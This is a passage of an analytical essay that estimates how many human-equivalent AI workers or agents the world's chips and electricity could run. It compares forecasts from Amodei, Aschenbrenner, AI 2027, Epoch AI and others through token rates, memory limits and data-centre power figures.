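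Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the argument its best-known form in October 2024. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone on tasks lasting weeks. The cluster that trained it could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He says the number of copies matches projected cluster sizes for about 2027, but gives no calculation or power figure. Aschenbrenner's projections imply roughly 3 gigawatts for the largest training cluster that year. At those speeds, a million copies on that cluster would amount to 3 to 33 million human-equivalents per gigawatt.

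Amodei bases the speed on AI systems of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. If a page has 500 words, they wrote 33 tokens a second. That is nearly 30 times as fast as a person types but only four times Epoch AI's figure for how fast a person thinks, so the lower end of his range is safer to use when counting minds.

In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei asks readers to imagine the "country of geniuses" as 50 million people who can take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. He offers these figures as an illustration and doesn't derive them.

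### Five methods that disagree

*Counting AGIs* (November 2024) is about a world in which AI reaches human level and then stops improving for some years, perhaps because a war over Taiwan cuts off the supply of chips. The number of copies would then largely determine how much AI changed society. The paper's estimates start from Epoch AI's projections of the largest possible training runs, and most assume a run lasts 100 days. They use four figures for human speed, from 1.2 tokens a second (typing) to 13.3 (Davidson's rate, interpreted as 10 words a second).

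| Method | Assumption | Human-equivalents in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Running costs rise in step with training compute, as for GPT-3 | 7,800–90,000 |
| 2 | A token costs no more than it did for GPT-4 | 6.1 billion |
| 3 | C is 10^15 FLOP/s | 22 million |
| 4 | Chips run a model 100 times the size of GPT-4 | 20–225 million |
| 5 | The model needs more tokens than a person for the same work | Methods 1–4, divided by 10 or more |

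Oddly, a bigger training run never yields more copies under the first method, which *Counting AGIs* calls the least appealing of the five. This follows from the formula above, in which the ratio of training compute to the compute needed to generate a token is always 3 × D. Fixing that ratio at GPT-3's value therefore assumes that a model in 2030 will train on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens. With GPT-4's ratio, the same method gives 52,000 to 5.9 million copies.

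Methods 2 and 3 both scale with the same projected training run, yet their results differ by a factor of almost 300. Method 2 multiplies a guess at ChatGPT's 2024 traffic, about 9 million tokens a second, by the growth in training compute, about 9,000-fold by 2030. Its result holds only if a human-level model uses no more compute per token than GPT-4, despite that growth. Method 3 uses Carlsmith's figure for the brain, so it has all of that figure's uncertainty.

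Method 4 accounts for memory limits. GPT-4 generates about 256 tokens a second per H100, so a model 100 times as large would generate 2.56. The estimate assumes one company has 102 million H100-equivalents in 2030. These would draw 143 gigawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each, so the method gives only 140,000 to 1.6 million human-equivalents per gigawatt. Better use of memory bandwidth might triple that, and chips made in 2030 will need less power per H100-equivalent.

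The fifth method makes the most useful correction, though nobody knows how large that correction should be. If a model needed a thousand times as many tokens as a person, the fourth method's estimate of 49.5 million (at human reading speed) would fall to 49,500.

*Counting AGIs* concludes that the population will probably be between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions. It also averages its estimates, excluding the ten highest and ten lowest, to get 61 million. That average means little because it combines estimates for different years between 2025 and 2035. Multiplying the average by three because AIs don't sleep, by four for rival AI projects and by two for ending all training raises it to 1.5 billion. The first multiplier converts human-equivalents into workers, and the other two add hardware.

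### A million copies on 6% of the compute

The compute forecast in AI 2027 calculates how fast chips can read their memory instead of how fast they can multiply. It assumes a chip that a leading company might design for itself, with 17.8 terabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 720 terabytes a second. A model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 5 terabytes at 4 bits each. After allowing for other uses, 11 terabytes are left for the sessions' records, enough for 440 sessions with 20,000 tokens of text each. To give every session one new token, the chip must read the model and all the records, a total of 16 terabytes, which it can do 45 times a second.

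In the forecast, the best model shrinks to 2 trillion parameters by the end of 2027, even as it becomes far more capable than any human researcher. The company, which uses about 10 gigawatts in all, devotes 6% of its computing to running AI researchers and 35% to their experiments, because more researchers would be of little use without computing to test their ideas.

The forecast's summary gives a million copies running at 50 times human speed, or 50 million human-equivalents. They would use 6% of 10 gigawatts, or 0.6 gigawatts, which comes to 83 million human-equivalents per gigawatt. But the detailed table gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second. At the forecast's human speed of 10 words a second, this comes to 19 million human-equivalents, or 32 million per gigawatt.

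The lower figure, from the table, is easier to believe. At 4 × 10^12 FLOP per token, the summary's figure requires 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, but the million H100-equivalents set aside for it can do only 2 × 10^21 at 8 bits. The table's figure requires about half the chips' 8-bit peak, or a quarter of their 4-bit peak if they run twice as fast at 4 bits. Both figures assume that the model shrinks. If it still had 10 trillion parameters, the same compute could run only a fifth as many copies.

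The next table compares the forecasts. Some of the differences come only from different assumptions about how fast people think, so the last column uses Davidson's 10 tokens a second for every forecast.

| Forecast | Human-equivalents | Power | Per gigawatt | Per gigawatt at 10 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, GPT-4 | 300,000 | 20 MW | 15 million | 15 million |
| Situational Awareness, 2027 | 100 million | 5–7.5 GW | 13–20 million | 2–3 million |
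| *Counting AGIs*, method 4, 2030 | 20–225 million | 143 GW | 0.14–1.6 million | 0.18 million |
| AI 2027, detailed table, end of 2027 | 19 million | 0.6 GW | 32 million | 43 million |

The highest figure in the last column is still more than 200 times the lowest. The lowest is calculated for a model 100 times the size of GPT-4 running on H100s, and the highest for a much smaller model running on chips designed for it.

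### One fast mind or fifty workers

One copy running at 50 times human speed is worth roughly 50 workers on a set of separate tasks, since it does them one after another in the time the workers take to do them side by side. It is worth more on a long chain of dependent steps, where it could finish a year's work in about a week while 50 workers would still need most of the year.

That assumes the fast copy never has to wait. Amodei points out that cells and animals grow at a fixed speed, and that hardware, other people and even existing software take time to respond. Suppose waiting takes up a tenth of the year. The fast copy then needs 0.1 + 0.9/50 = 0.118 years, or 43 days, so it is only 8.5 times as fast as a person. It would spend 85% of that time waiting, though the chips could run other copies in the meantime.

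Faster copies also need more computing per token. In the 10-trillion-parameter example from AI 2027, a thousand chips can run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second. Spreading each instance of the model over ten chips and giving it only ten sessions yields 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy is 30 times as fast, but together they produce about a fifteenth as many tokens.

Aschenbrenner uses a gentler rule from the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, that a company can trade k^3 copies of a model for one that runs k^2 times as fast. With k = 5, the company trades 125 copies for one that runs 25 times as fast, and loses four fifths of the total thinking. Situational Awareness applies this rule to models that already run at five times human speed and gets a million copies at about 100 times human speed. The number of copies looks several times too high, because 100 million human-equivalents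 at five times human speed are only 20 million copies, which the trade would turn into 160,000 faster ones.

More workers may not help much either. Aschenbrenner takes seriously an objection from his friend James Bradbury, that tens of thousands of academics already study machine learning but don't contribute more to progress at the leading companies. This is presumably partly because academics lack the companies' chips, which supports the view that computing power for experiments is the real limit. Aschenbrenner accepts that a millionfold increase in research effort wouldn't make progress a million times faster, and argues for a tenfold speed-up. If he's right, the size of the AI workforce is a poor guide to how much it would speed up research.

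### The forecasts' hardware in late 2026

The hardware forecasts have held up well so far. In 2024, Situational Awareness projected that by around 2026 a training cluster would have about a million H100-equivalents and draw a gigawatt. Epoch AI's estimate for Stargate Abilene is also about a million H100-equivalents, counted at 8 bits, with a power draw slightly above a gigawatt.

AI 2027 expected the world to have 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI has since estimated about 20 million. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's share at that point at 10% to 15%, or 2 to 3 million. This fits AI 2027's forecast that the leading company would use an average of 1 million during 2025 and 4 million during 2026. However, Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's chips indirectly, starting from the megawatts OpenAI adds each year and assuming a mix of chips based on Nvidia's sales (*AI Chip Users Documentation*).

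The forecast puts the worldwide total at 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, based on growth of 2.25-fold a year. Li estimates that 8-bit computing power has recently grown 2.6-fold a year, which would take 20 million H100-equivalents to about 50 million in a year. The forecast overestimated the Rubin chip's 16-bit performance at 6 × 10^15 FLOP/s, 50% more than NVIDIA now lists.

Counting only the AIs that one company's training cluster could run may give too low a total. If an AI could do any job that a person can do remotely, its owner could earn more from a rented chip than almost any other customer could, and could use the profits to rent more. *Counting AGIs* sets this possibility aside on the grounds that rival companies would compete for the same chips, or that a government would keep the model on its own machines. Government secrecy could hold the number down for a time,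 but competition wouldn't if the rivals also had human-level AIs, because the chips would run AI workers whichever company rented them.

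## Epoch AI's two counts of digital workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the hardware to run about 7 million digital workers. A year later, it estimated that the AI chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run tens or hundreds of millions of agents. Epoch AI used models that companies were already running, while Davidson, Aschenbrenner and Amodei had to guess what future models would need. Epoch AI's inputs are therefore easier to check, but its counts cover only the work those existing models can do.

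### How many tokens GPT-5 generates in a day

Epoch AI started with OpenAI's chips. Using reports in The Information, a technology news site, it estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44% of them for inference, or about 480,000. At 8 bits an H100 does 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so at full speed these chips would do

480,000 × (2 × 10^15) × 86,400 = 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP a day.

Epoch AI's figure is about 10^25, which corresponds to a utilization of 12%, within its usual range of 5% to 30%.

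OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's size. Epoch AI guesses that the model has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, so each token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP. Dividing 10^25 FLOP a day by those figures gives 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day, which Epoch AI rounds to 10 to 100 trillion.

Epoch AI also estimated the number of tokens from usage. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, 5.8 times as many as a year earlier, and at that rate of growth would reach about 4 billion by September. Epoch AI assumed that each message used 4,000 tokens and that other companies' software calling the model added another 25%, for a total of 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two approaches gives a median of 19 trillion.

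As a check, Epoch AI cites the roughly 35 trillion tokens a day that Google's models processed in July 2025. But Google's totals very likely include the tokens its models read as well as those they write, as Epoch AI noted in its May 2026 article on a possible compute crunch. If the models read eight tokens for every one they write, only about 4 trillion of the 35 trillion were output. The GPT-5 figure may also include input tokens, since 4,000 tokens is about 3,000 words, which is a lot for one ChatGPT reply, even with some hidden reasoning.

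### How many tokens make a working day

Epoch AI then had to decide how many tokens equal one person's daily work. Human thinking speed implies 240,000 tokens a day. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens would be the work of 80 million people, but only if a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a human one.

Epoch AI tested that assumption with data from METR, a research organisation that times people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. It would therefore need 0.8 to 8 million tokens for an eight-hour day of such work, which is 3 to 33 times as many as a person's thinking speed implies. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens a day would be enough for 2.4 million to 24 million digital workers.

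Software may not be typical of other work. GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would imply, so Epoch AI combined the two conversions rather than rely on either alone. This gave a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

That interval is wide mostly because it comes from dividing one uncertain number by another. Dividing 100 trillion tokens a day by 240,000 per worker gives about 420 million workers, while dividing 10 trillion by 8 million gives 1.25 million. The median is near the middle of the range from METR's tasks, so the estimate of 80 million from thinking speed seems to have had little effect on it. If GPT-5 read most of the 19 trillion tokens, while the METR figures cover only tokens it wrote, then 7 million is several times too high.

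Seven million digital workers would be more than three times the workforce of the world's largest employer and about 700 times the staff of the leading AI companies. The second comparison matters more if the digital workers can do AI research.

Epoch AI's digital worker works eight hours a day, so 7 million of them equal 2.3 million human-equivalents running nonstop. At 1.4 kilowatts each, OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents would draw 0.67 gigawatts. That gives 3.5 million human-equivalents per gigawatt, with an interval of 0.2 million to 150 million.

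The power per chip is uncertain too, since OpenAI also had newer chips. Epoch AI lists a data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic with about 700,000 H100-equivalents on 1.1 gigawatts, or 1.6 kilowatts each. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's 15 million H100-equivalents needed over 10 gigawatts, or at least about 0.7 kilowatts each. The central figure would be 3.1 million per gigawatt at the first rate and about 7 million at the second.

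### The same chips, counted in brains

Epoch AI also tried the older method on the same hardware. If a brain needs 10^15 FLOP/s, then OpenAI's inference chips could run

10^25 / (10^15 × 86,400) ≈ 116,000 brains.

The post rounds this to 100,000 and describes it as about 500 times smaller than its own estimate. But 7 million is only 70 times 100,000. (A gap of 500 would fit an estimate of about 50 million.)

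Even a 70-fold gap is too high, because the two counts use different units. The 116,000 brains run day and night, while each of the 7 million workers works eight hours a day. The brains are equivalent to about 350,000 eight-hour workers, so the real gap is 20-fold.

A 20-fold gap is small for this subject. Spreading 10^25 FLOP a day over 2.3 million human-equivalents gives each one about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is a twentieth of the usual 10^15 but inside the range of 10^13 to 10^17 that Carlsmith finds plausible. So the token count doesn't contradict the estimates from neuroscience. Those estimates would give the same count if thinking takes less computation than Carlsmith's middle figure, or if software tasks use only part of what a brain can do.

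### From memory shipments to agents

For the 2026 estimate, Epoch AI changed both the hardware and the unit of work. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarises the method, which starts with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips beside an AI processor, because its supply limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Li calculated how many GB300-equivalents the shipments for 2025 through 2027 could equip, then multiplied by the number of agents each could run at once. Li counts each uninterrupted session on the kind of model that powers Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex as one agent.

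Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports a range of about 30 to 170 million agents on frontier models, which would work as many hours a week as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. Dividing the employee figures by 4.2 gives a slightly more exact range of 33 to 171 million agents. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is at the low end, with 30 to 60 million. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient model whose weights anyone can download, is far above the rest at 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

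The DeepSeek figure is easier to check because outsiders can run the model on their own chips and measure it. NVIDIA reports that one GB300 can serve 57.5 agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro. If Li used that rate, 1.9 billion agents would need 33 million GB300s, which would draw about 69 gigawatts at 2.1 kilowatts each. The 2026 estimate would then be 27 million agents per gigawatt on DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.5 to 2.5 million on frontier models.

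Counting by memory gives a smaller fleet than counting by arithmetic. If the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 grow 2.6-fold a year, there will be 135 million by the end of 2027. Those could do as much 8-bit arithmetic as 54 million GB300s, while the count by memory gives 33 million. This gap makes sense, because a Rubin does 3.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as a GB300 but has hardly any more memory.

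There may not be enough demand for all these agents. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the hardware served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenues have been growing fivefold a year, and even at that rate would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Li and Bye therefore take seriously the possibility of a glut of computing capacity. In May, Epoch AI had expected a shortage, because demand for tokens seemed to be growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them only 3.4-fold. The estimate is of how many agents the chips could run, and companies may also take longer to build the data centres than to buy the chips.

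### An agent's speed

NVIDIA's figure comes from a benchmark by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware. According to the company's *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), the benchmark replays recorded sessions in which agents fixed problems in public software projects, including simulated pauses while the agents used tools. It adds agents until the system can no longer serve them all at a target speed, then records the largest number the system could serve at that speed.

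The count therefore depends on the target speed. NVIDIA's figure of 61,400 agents per megawatt is for its GB300 rack running each agent at 30 tokens a second. At 20 tokens a second, Forkast reports 91,507. Both work out to about 1.8 million tokens a second per megawatt. Total output is roughly fixed between these two speeds, so operators can serve more agents by running each one more slowly.

The benchmark's figure of 61,400 agents per megawatt counts only the power that the processor and its memory draw, which works out at about 940 watts for each GB300. All-in power is more than twice that, which is why the figure above is 27 million agents per gigawatt rather than 61 million.

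One session at 30 tokens a second is also a different unit from Epoch AI's digital worker of 2025. If DeepSeek V4 Pro needs as many tokens as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks, one person's work takes between 28 and 280 tokens a second. A gigawatt would then support between 3 million and 29 million human-equivalents, and the count of 27 million sessions is close to the top of that range.

### Why memory limits the number of agents

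Batching means serving many sessions at once so that they share each read of the model's weights. It works less well for agents than for chatbots because each session needs its own KV cache, which grows with the length of its text, and agents read a lot of text.

SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets* reports that in 393 recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median request contained 142,000 input tokens and produced 444 output tokens. The input is long because each request includes most of the session's history, such as files the agent has opened and the results of its tests. NVIDIA, citing data from the model marketplace OpenRouter, says a single agentic request uses 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

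Processing all that text again each time would take an enormous amount of arithmetic, so operators store the processed text and reuse it. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that what an agent's request needs is already stored more than 95% of the time. With 95% of a 142,000-token input already stored, the chips have only about 7,000 new tokens to process. This saves arithmetic but uses more memory, because the stored text has to stay where the chips can reach it quickly.

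Kimi K2.6, the model in Epoch AI's worked example, has weights that take up 500 gigabytes, and each agent with 142,000 tokens of text takes up about 5 more. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, which leaves room for 28 agents after loading the weights, or 3.5 per chip. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20,700 gigabytes, enough for the weights and about 4,000 agents, or 56 per chip. Each GB300 has only 3.6 times as much memory as an H100 but can hold 16 times as many agents, because each copy of the weights is spread over 72 chips rather than eight.

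Having room for 4,000 agents doesn't mean that the rack can run them at a useful speed. The chips still have to read the weights and every agent's KV cache for each new round of tokens. At the 30% of peak memory bandwidth that Epoch AI found in practice, this rack reads 173 terabytes a second. At 30 tokens a second, the limit is

(173 / 30 − 0.5) / 0.005 ≈ 1,050 agents,

where 0.5 and 0.005 are the terabytes taken up by the weights and by one agent's text. That is about 15 per chip.

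Speculative decoding raises the limit by having a small, fast model predict the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this roughly triples the output from each read of memory, which would allow about 3,400 agents in this example. The chips may reach their arithmetic limit before then, since they also have to process new input.

In Epoch AI's May estimates, output falls sharply as inputs get longer if nothing is reused. With inputs of 8,000 tokens, the world's GB200s and GB300s at the end of 2025 could have generated 20 billion tokens a second on a model like Kimi K2.6. The figure falls to 6 billion with inputs of 25,000 tokens and to 500 million with 128,000, a 40-fold drop from the first figure.

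Agents also spend time waiting. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference* explains that a session alternates between model requests, tool use, and pauses. An agent waiting for a test to finish needs no arithmetic, but its text still takes up memory unless the operator moves it to slower, cheaper storage. Artificial Analysis assumes a median pause of one second. If tools take minutes, the chips could serve more agents, provided there is room to store all their text.

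### Two independent counts

At least two other people have estimated how many workers the world's AI chips could replace. Milkweed's *Compute as People* estimates 8 million for the chips that existed at the end of 2024, and 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* estimates 6.8 million for early 2026.

Milkweed also uses METR's data, but converts from dollars instead of tokens. On tasks that models could do reliably, about $80 of AI usage replaced 13 hours of human work, or roughly $6 an hour, which is within Epoch AI's range of $1 to $10 for GPT-5. Renting an H100 from Amazon cost about twice as much per hour, so Milkweed equates an hour of labour with half an hour of H100 time. NVIDIA's installed chips amounted to 4 million H100-equivalents, which would equal 8 million workers if all the chips ran models.

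The rental price is the weak point of the estimate. Aschenbrenner's $1 an hour for an A100 implies $2 to $3 for an H100. At $2.50, an hour of labour would take nearly two and a half hours on an H100, and the count would fall from 8 million to 1.6 million. However, part of the $6 is the AI company's profit, which doesn't pay for chips, and allowing for this would raise the count.

01.me starts with 6 million chips, counted in H200s (an H200 is an H100 with more memory), and assigns 60% of them to inference. It assumes that an eight-chip server generates 3,000 tokens a second at its peak but averages 1,500, because operators must leave room for busy periods. At 100 tokens a second for each digital employee, a server supports 15, and the 3.6 million inference chips support 6.8 million digital employees.

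That speed is close to what Epoch AI allows for. At 100 tokens a second, an eight-hour day comes to 2.9 million tokens, near the middle of the 0.8 to 8 million that GPT-5 would use on METR's tasks. But Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than three times as many as 01.me assumes.

01.me also assumes that reading takes almost no compute, because agents reuse most of their text. That estimate seems too low. Even with 95% reuse, the typical Claude Code request has about 16 new input tokens for every output token. NVIDIA reports that an H200 can serve only 1.4 agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro at 30 tokens a second, or 42 tokens a second in all, while 01.me assumes 188. However, DeepSeek V4 Pro may be an unusually poor fit for the H200, and Artificial Analysis set up the H200 test without the tuning that NVIDIA did for the GB300.

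Milkweed and 01.me both understate their results when they compare them with the world's billion knowledge workers. Milkweed counts 8 million sessions as about 1% of that workforce, and 01.me counts 6.8 million as 0.7%, but a session can run all week while a person works 40 hours. The sessions are equivalent to 34 million and 28 million full-time workers, or about 3% of the total in each case.

The same mistake affects one of 01.me's checks. It divides the AI industry's annual revenue of about $90 billion by the price of 160 hours of tokens a month and gets roughly 8 million employees, each working 160 hours a month. The 6.8 million workers in the other count can work all 730 hours in a month, so the two results are almost four times apart even though the headcounts look similar.

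The next table puts the counts on one scale, using 1.4 kilowatts per H100 or H200 and 2.1 kilowatts per GB300. It counts each continuously running agent as one human-equivalent, an assumption discussed in the later comparison of the counts.

| Count | Chips | Human-equivalents per chip | Human-equivalents | Per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025, GPT-5 | 480,000 H100-equivalents | 4.9 | 2.3 million | 3.5 million |
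| Epoch AI, 2025, by brain | 480,000 H100-equivalents | 0.24 | 116,000 | 170,000 |
| Milkweed | 4 million H100-equivalents | 2 | 8 million | 1.4 million |
| 01.me | 3.6 million H200-equivalents | 1.9 | 6.8 million | 1.3 million |
| Li and Bye, frontier models | 33 million GB300-equivalents | 1–5 | 33–171 million | 0.5–2.5 million |
| Li and Bye, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33 million GB300-equivalents | 57.5 | 1.9 billion | 27 million |

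The totals differ by a factor of about 16,000, from 116,000 to 1.9 billion, but the figures per gigawatt differ only by a factor of 160. Most of the difference between the published numbers comes from how many chips each author counts. Apart from the brain-based figure and DeepSeek V4 Pro, all the rows fall between half a million and 3.5 million per gigawatt. That agreement is encouraging, but it is partly due to Milkweed and Epoch AI both using METR's tasks.

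DeepSeek V4 Pro is so far ahead because it is an efficient model running on hardware that suits it. On H200s it would run 1.4 agents per chip, or about a million per gigawatt, which is no better than the other counts. GB300s run nearly 30 times as many agents per gigawatt of facility power, although each chip does only 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H200. Some of that gain may come from tuning, but the Kimi example suggests that much of it comes from sharing one copy of the weights across a whole rack.

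Li and 01.me also disagree about what limits the supply of chips. 01.me argues that advanced packaging, the process that joins a processor to its memory, is scarcer than the memory itself. It estimates that half the world's packaging capacity would be enough for about 40 million chips, while half the world's high-bandwidth memory would be enough for about 80 million. If that is right, memory shipments overstate how many chips manufacturers can make, and the 2026 totals are too high. The figures per gigawatt would stay the same.

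### More agents from the same power

Li estimates that the capacity of all the world's chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Much of that growth comes from companies buying more chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. More chips need more power, so most of this growth doesn't increase the number of agents one gigawatt can run.

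Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 removes the growth in computing power. The world's chips could run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year before for the same amount of 8-bit arithmetic, because newer chips have faster memory and better connections. If chips also do 40% more arithmetic per joule each year, a gigawatt can run about 2.5 times as many agents on the same model each year as the year before. This figure is rough because the 40% describes new chips, while Li's estimate covers the whole stock of chips.

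It may also be too high for a typical year. In May, Epoch AI estimated that arithmetic capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year and memory bandwidth 4.1-fold, and that the capacity to run a fixed model would follow the slower of the two. On those figures, agents per gigawatt would grow only about as fast as energy efficiency. The later estimate also accounts for communication between chips, which the May model didn't treat separately. The move from eight-chip servers to whole racks produced a large gain that manufacturers can't easily repeat.

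Models are also becoming more efficient. Stewart cites David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, who found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen about 47% a quarter over the past three years. That compounds to a fall of about 13-fold a year, four times as fast as the decline in the cost of DNA sequencing. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year for frontier models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering.

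The cost of an agent can fall 13-fold without a gigawatt running 13 times as many agents. *The Price of Progress* attributes the fall partly to better hardware and algorithms and partly to economic forces, which can lower prices without saving energy. 01.me estimates that a digital employee who costs the final customer $2,950 a month needs $125 of infrastructure, including about $30 of electricity. The rest of the price is profit and other costs along the supply chain, so competition could cut the price several times over while the chips drew as much power as before. For fixed performance, the yearly growth in agents per gigawatt is probably between the 2.5-fold gain from hardware and the 13-fold fall in prices.

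In practice, companies haven't held performance fixed. Epoch AI's 2025 count for GPT-5 works out to 3.5 million human-equivalents per gigawatt. Its 2026 count for frontier models works out to between 0.5 and 2.5 million, even though chips had improved. The methods differ too much to say that the number has fallen, but there's no sign of a large rise. 01.me expects this to continue through 2027, with developers using every gain in efficiency to make agents more capable. It doesn't expect them to start selling cheaper models that are good enough until 2028, and its projected total rises from 62 million that year to 1.4 billion in 2030.

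The same chips can run 11 to 58 times as many agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro as on frontier models. If costs keep falling 13-fold a year and energy use falls at the same rate, a model with today's frontier performance will need as little energy in 11 to 19 months as DeepSeek V4 Pro needs now.

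## Today's data centres and grids

AI data centres used an average of about 18 gigawatts in 2025. Most estimates from Epoch AI, Milkweed and 01.me fall between half a million and 3.5 million human-equivalents per gigawatt, so that much power could run roughly 9 to 62 million of them. The world uses more than 180 times as much electricity as AI data centres do. In theory, that could run billions of human-equivalents, but nobody has made the chips needed.

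### How much power there is

Energy statistics usually come in terawatt-hours a year, and 8.76 terawatt-hours a year is an average of one gigawatt. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) cites International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that all data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. AI-focused sites used 155 of those terawatt-hours, or 18 gigawatts. The rest went to services such as email, video streaming and online banking. These figures include cooling and lighting, so they measure the same thing as P in the formula.

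Another widely used estimate, from S&P Global, is 788 terawatt-hours a year, or an average of 90 gigawatts. Our World in Data explains that S&P includes cryptocurrency mining, which probably accounts for 150 to 200 terawatt-hours of the difference. S&P also works from the capacity of data centres and has to assume how much of that capacity is in use.

IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that all data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030. The agency's later outlook raises this to about 1,000 terawatt-hours, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The higher figure is equivalent to an average power of about 114 gigawatts.

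The United States uses roughly 4,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 460 gigawatts. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* puts world consumption in 2025 at 28,600 terawatt-hours, an average of 3,260 gigawatts. Power stations generated about 31,800 terawatt-hours, but they use some of that themselves and some is lost in the wires.

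These figures are all averages, but news reports about data centres usually give nameplate capacity, the most power a site or power station can handle, which can be much higher. American power stations, for example, have a nameplate capacity of about 1,200 gigawatts, over two and a half times the country's average use.

Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold through 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, close to New York State's peak demand. This nameplate figure assumes every chip runs at full power at once. Quarterly sales figures from Epoch AI imply that the chips sold through 2024 needed about 13 gigawatts, so the average capacity during 2025 was around 22 gigawatts. AI sites typically draw 60–80% of their capacity, which gives an average draw of 13 to 17 gigawatts, fairly close to the IEA's 18.

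Thirty gigawatts spread over 20 million H100-equivalents is 1.5 kilowatts each, close to the 1.4 kilowatts per H100 used in the earlier counts. The Decoder's figure of over 10 gigawatts for 15 million H100-equivalents probably covers only the chips. If so, the estimate derived from it, 7 million human-equivalents per gigawatt, is about double what it should be.

The total has grown a lot since, and should reach roughly 60 gigawatts of nameplate demand by the end of 2026. Epoch AI finds that the amount of new computing power added grows 2.5-fold a year. Chips also become 40% more efficient each year, so the power that new chips need grows about 1.8-fold a year. Chips sold in 2025 added about 17 gigawatts, so those sold in 2026 should add about 30. Not all of the total will be in use, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips on delivery and companies may take a while to install them.

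### How many workers each supply could run

The table uses three counts per gigawatt. The low count, 200,000, comes from the worked example with C at 10^15 FLOP/s. The middle count, 2 million, is typical of the counts based on tokens and agents. The high count, 20 million, comes from the worked example with C at 10^13 FLOP/s and is close to the count for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Supply | Average power | Low | Middle | High | Middle, in full-time workers |
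|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI data centres, 2025 | 18 GW | 3.5 million | 35 million | 350 million | 150 million |
| All data centres, 2025 | 55 GW | 11 million | 110 million | 1.1 billion | 460 million |
| All data centres, 2030 (IEA) | 114 GW | 23 million | 230 million | 2.3 billion | 960 million |
| US electricity | 460 GW | 92 million | 920 million | 9.2 billion | 3.9 billion |
| World electricity | 3,260 GW | 650 million | 6.5 billion | 65 billion | 27 billion |
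| *World's knowledge workers* | | | | | *about 1 billion* |
| *All the world's workers* | | | | | *about 3.5 billion* |

At the middle count of minds per gigawatt, matching the hours of all the world's knowledge workers would take about 120 gigawatts, slightly more than the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030. It would take 12 gigawatts at the high count, less than AI data centres used in 2025, and 1,200 gigawatts at the low count, over a third of the world's electricity. Whether power would limit the automation of office work therefore depends on which count is right.

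Matching the hours worked by everyone with a job would take about 420 gigawatts at the middle count, a little less electricity than the United States uses. But much of that work is physical, and chips can't do it without robots.

Only the first row describes hardware built for AI, and companies use much of that hardware for training and experiments. If the whole industry ran models on 44% of its chips, the share Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, the middle figure would fall from 35 million to about 15 million. Using all the power in the second row would mean shutting down the rest of the internet and refitting the buildings. Using all the power in either of the last two supply rows would leave no electricity for anything else.

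The true count could also be lower than the low count. All the world's electricity would run 6.5 million human-equivalents if C is 10^17, the top of Carlsmith's range, and about 650 if C is 10^21.

### One worker per chip

An essay published in early 2025 used forecasts of data-centre power to estimate how large an AI workforce that power could support. It assumed that one AI worker would need one H100 GPU drawing 500 watts. This was a guess about how far costs would fall, since no AI system at the time could do everything a worker does.

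The essay took a forecast that data centres would use 12% of American electricity by 2030, and gave 40% of that to AI:

4,000 × 0.12 × 0.4 = 192 terawatt-hours a year.

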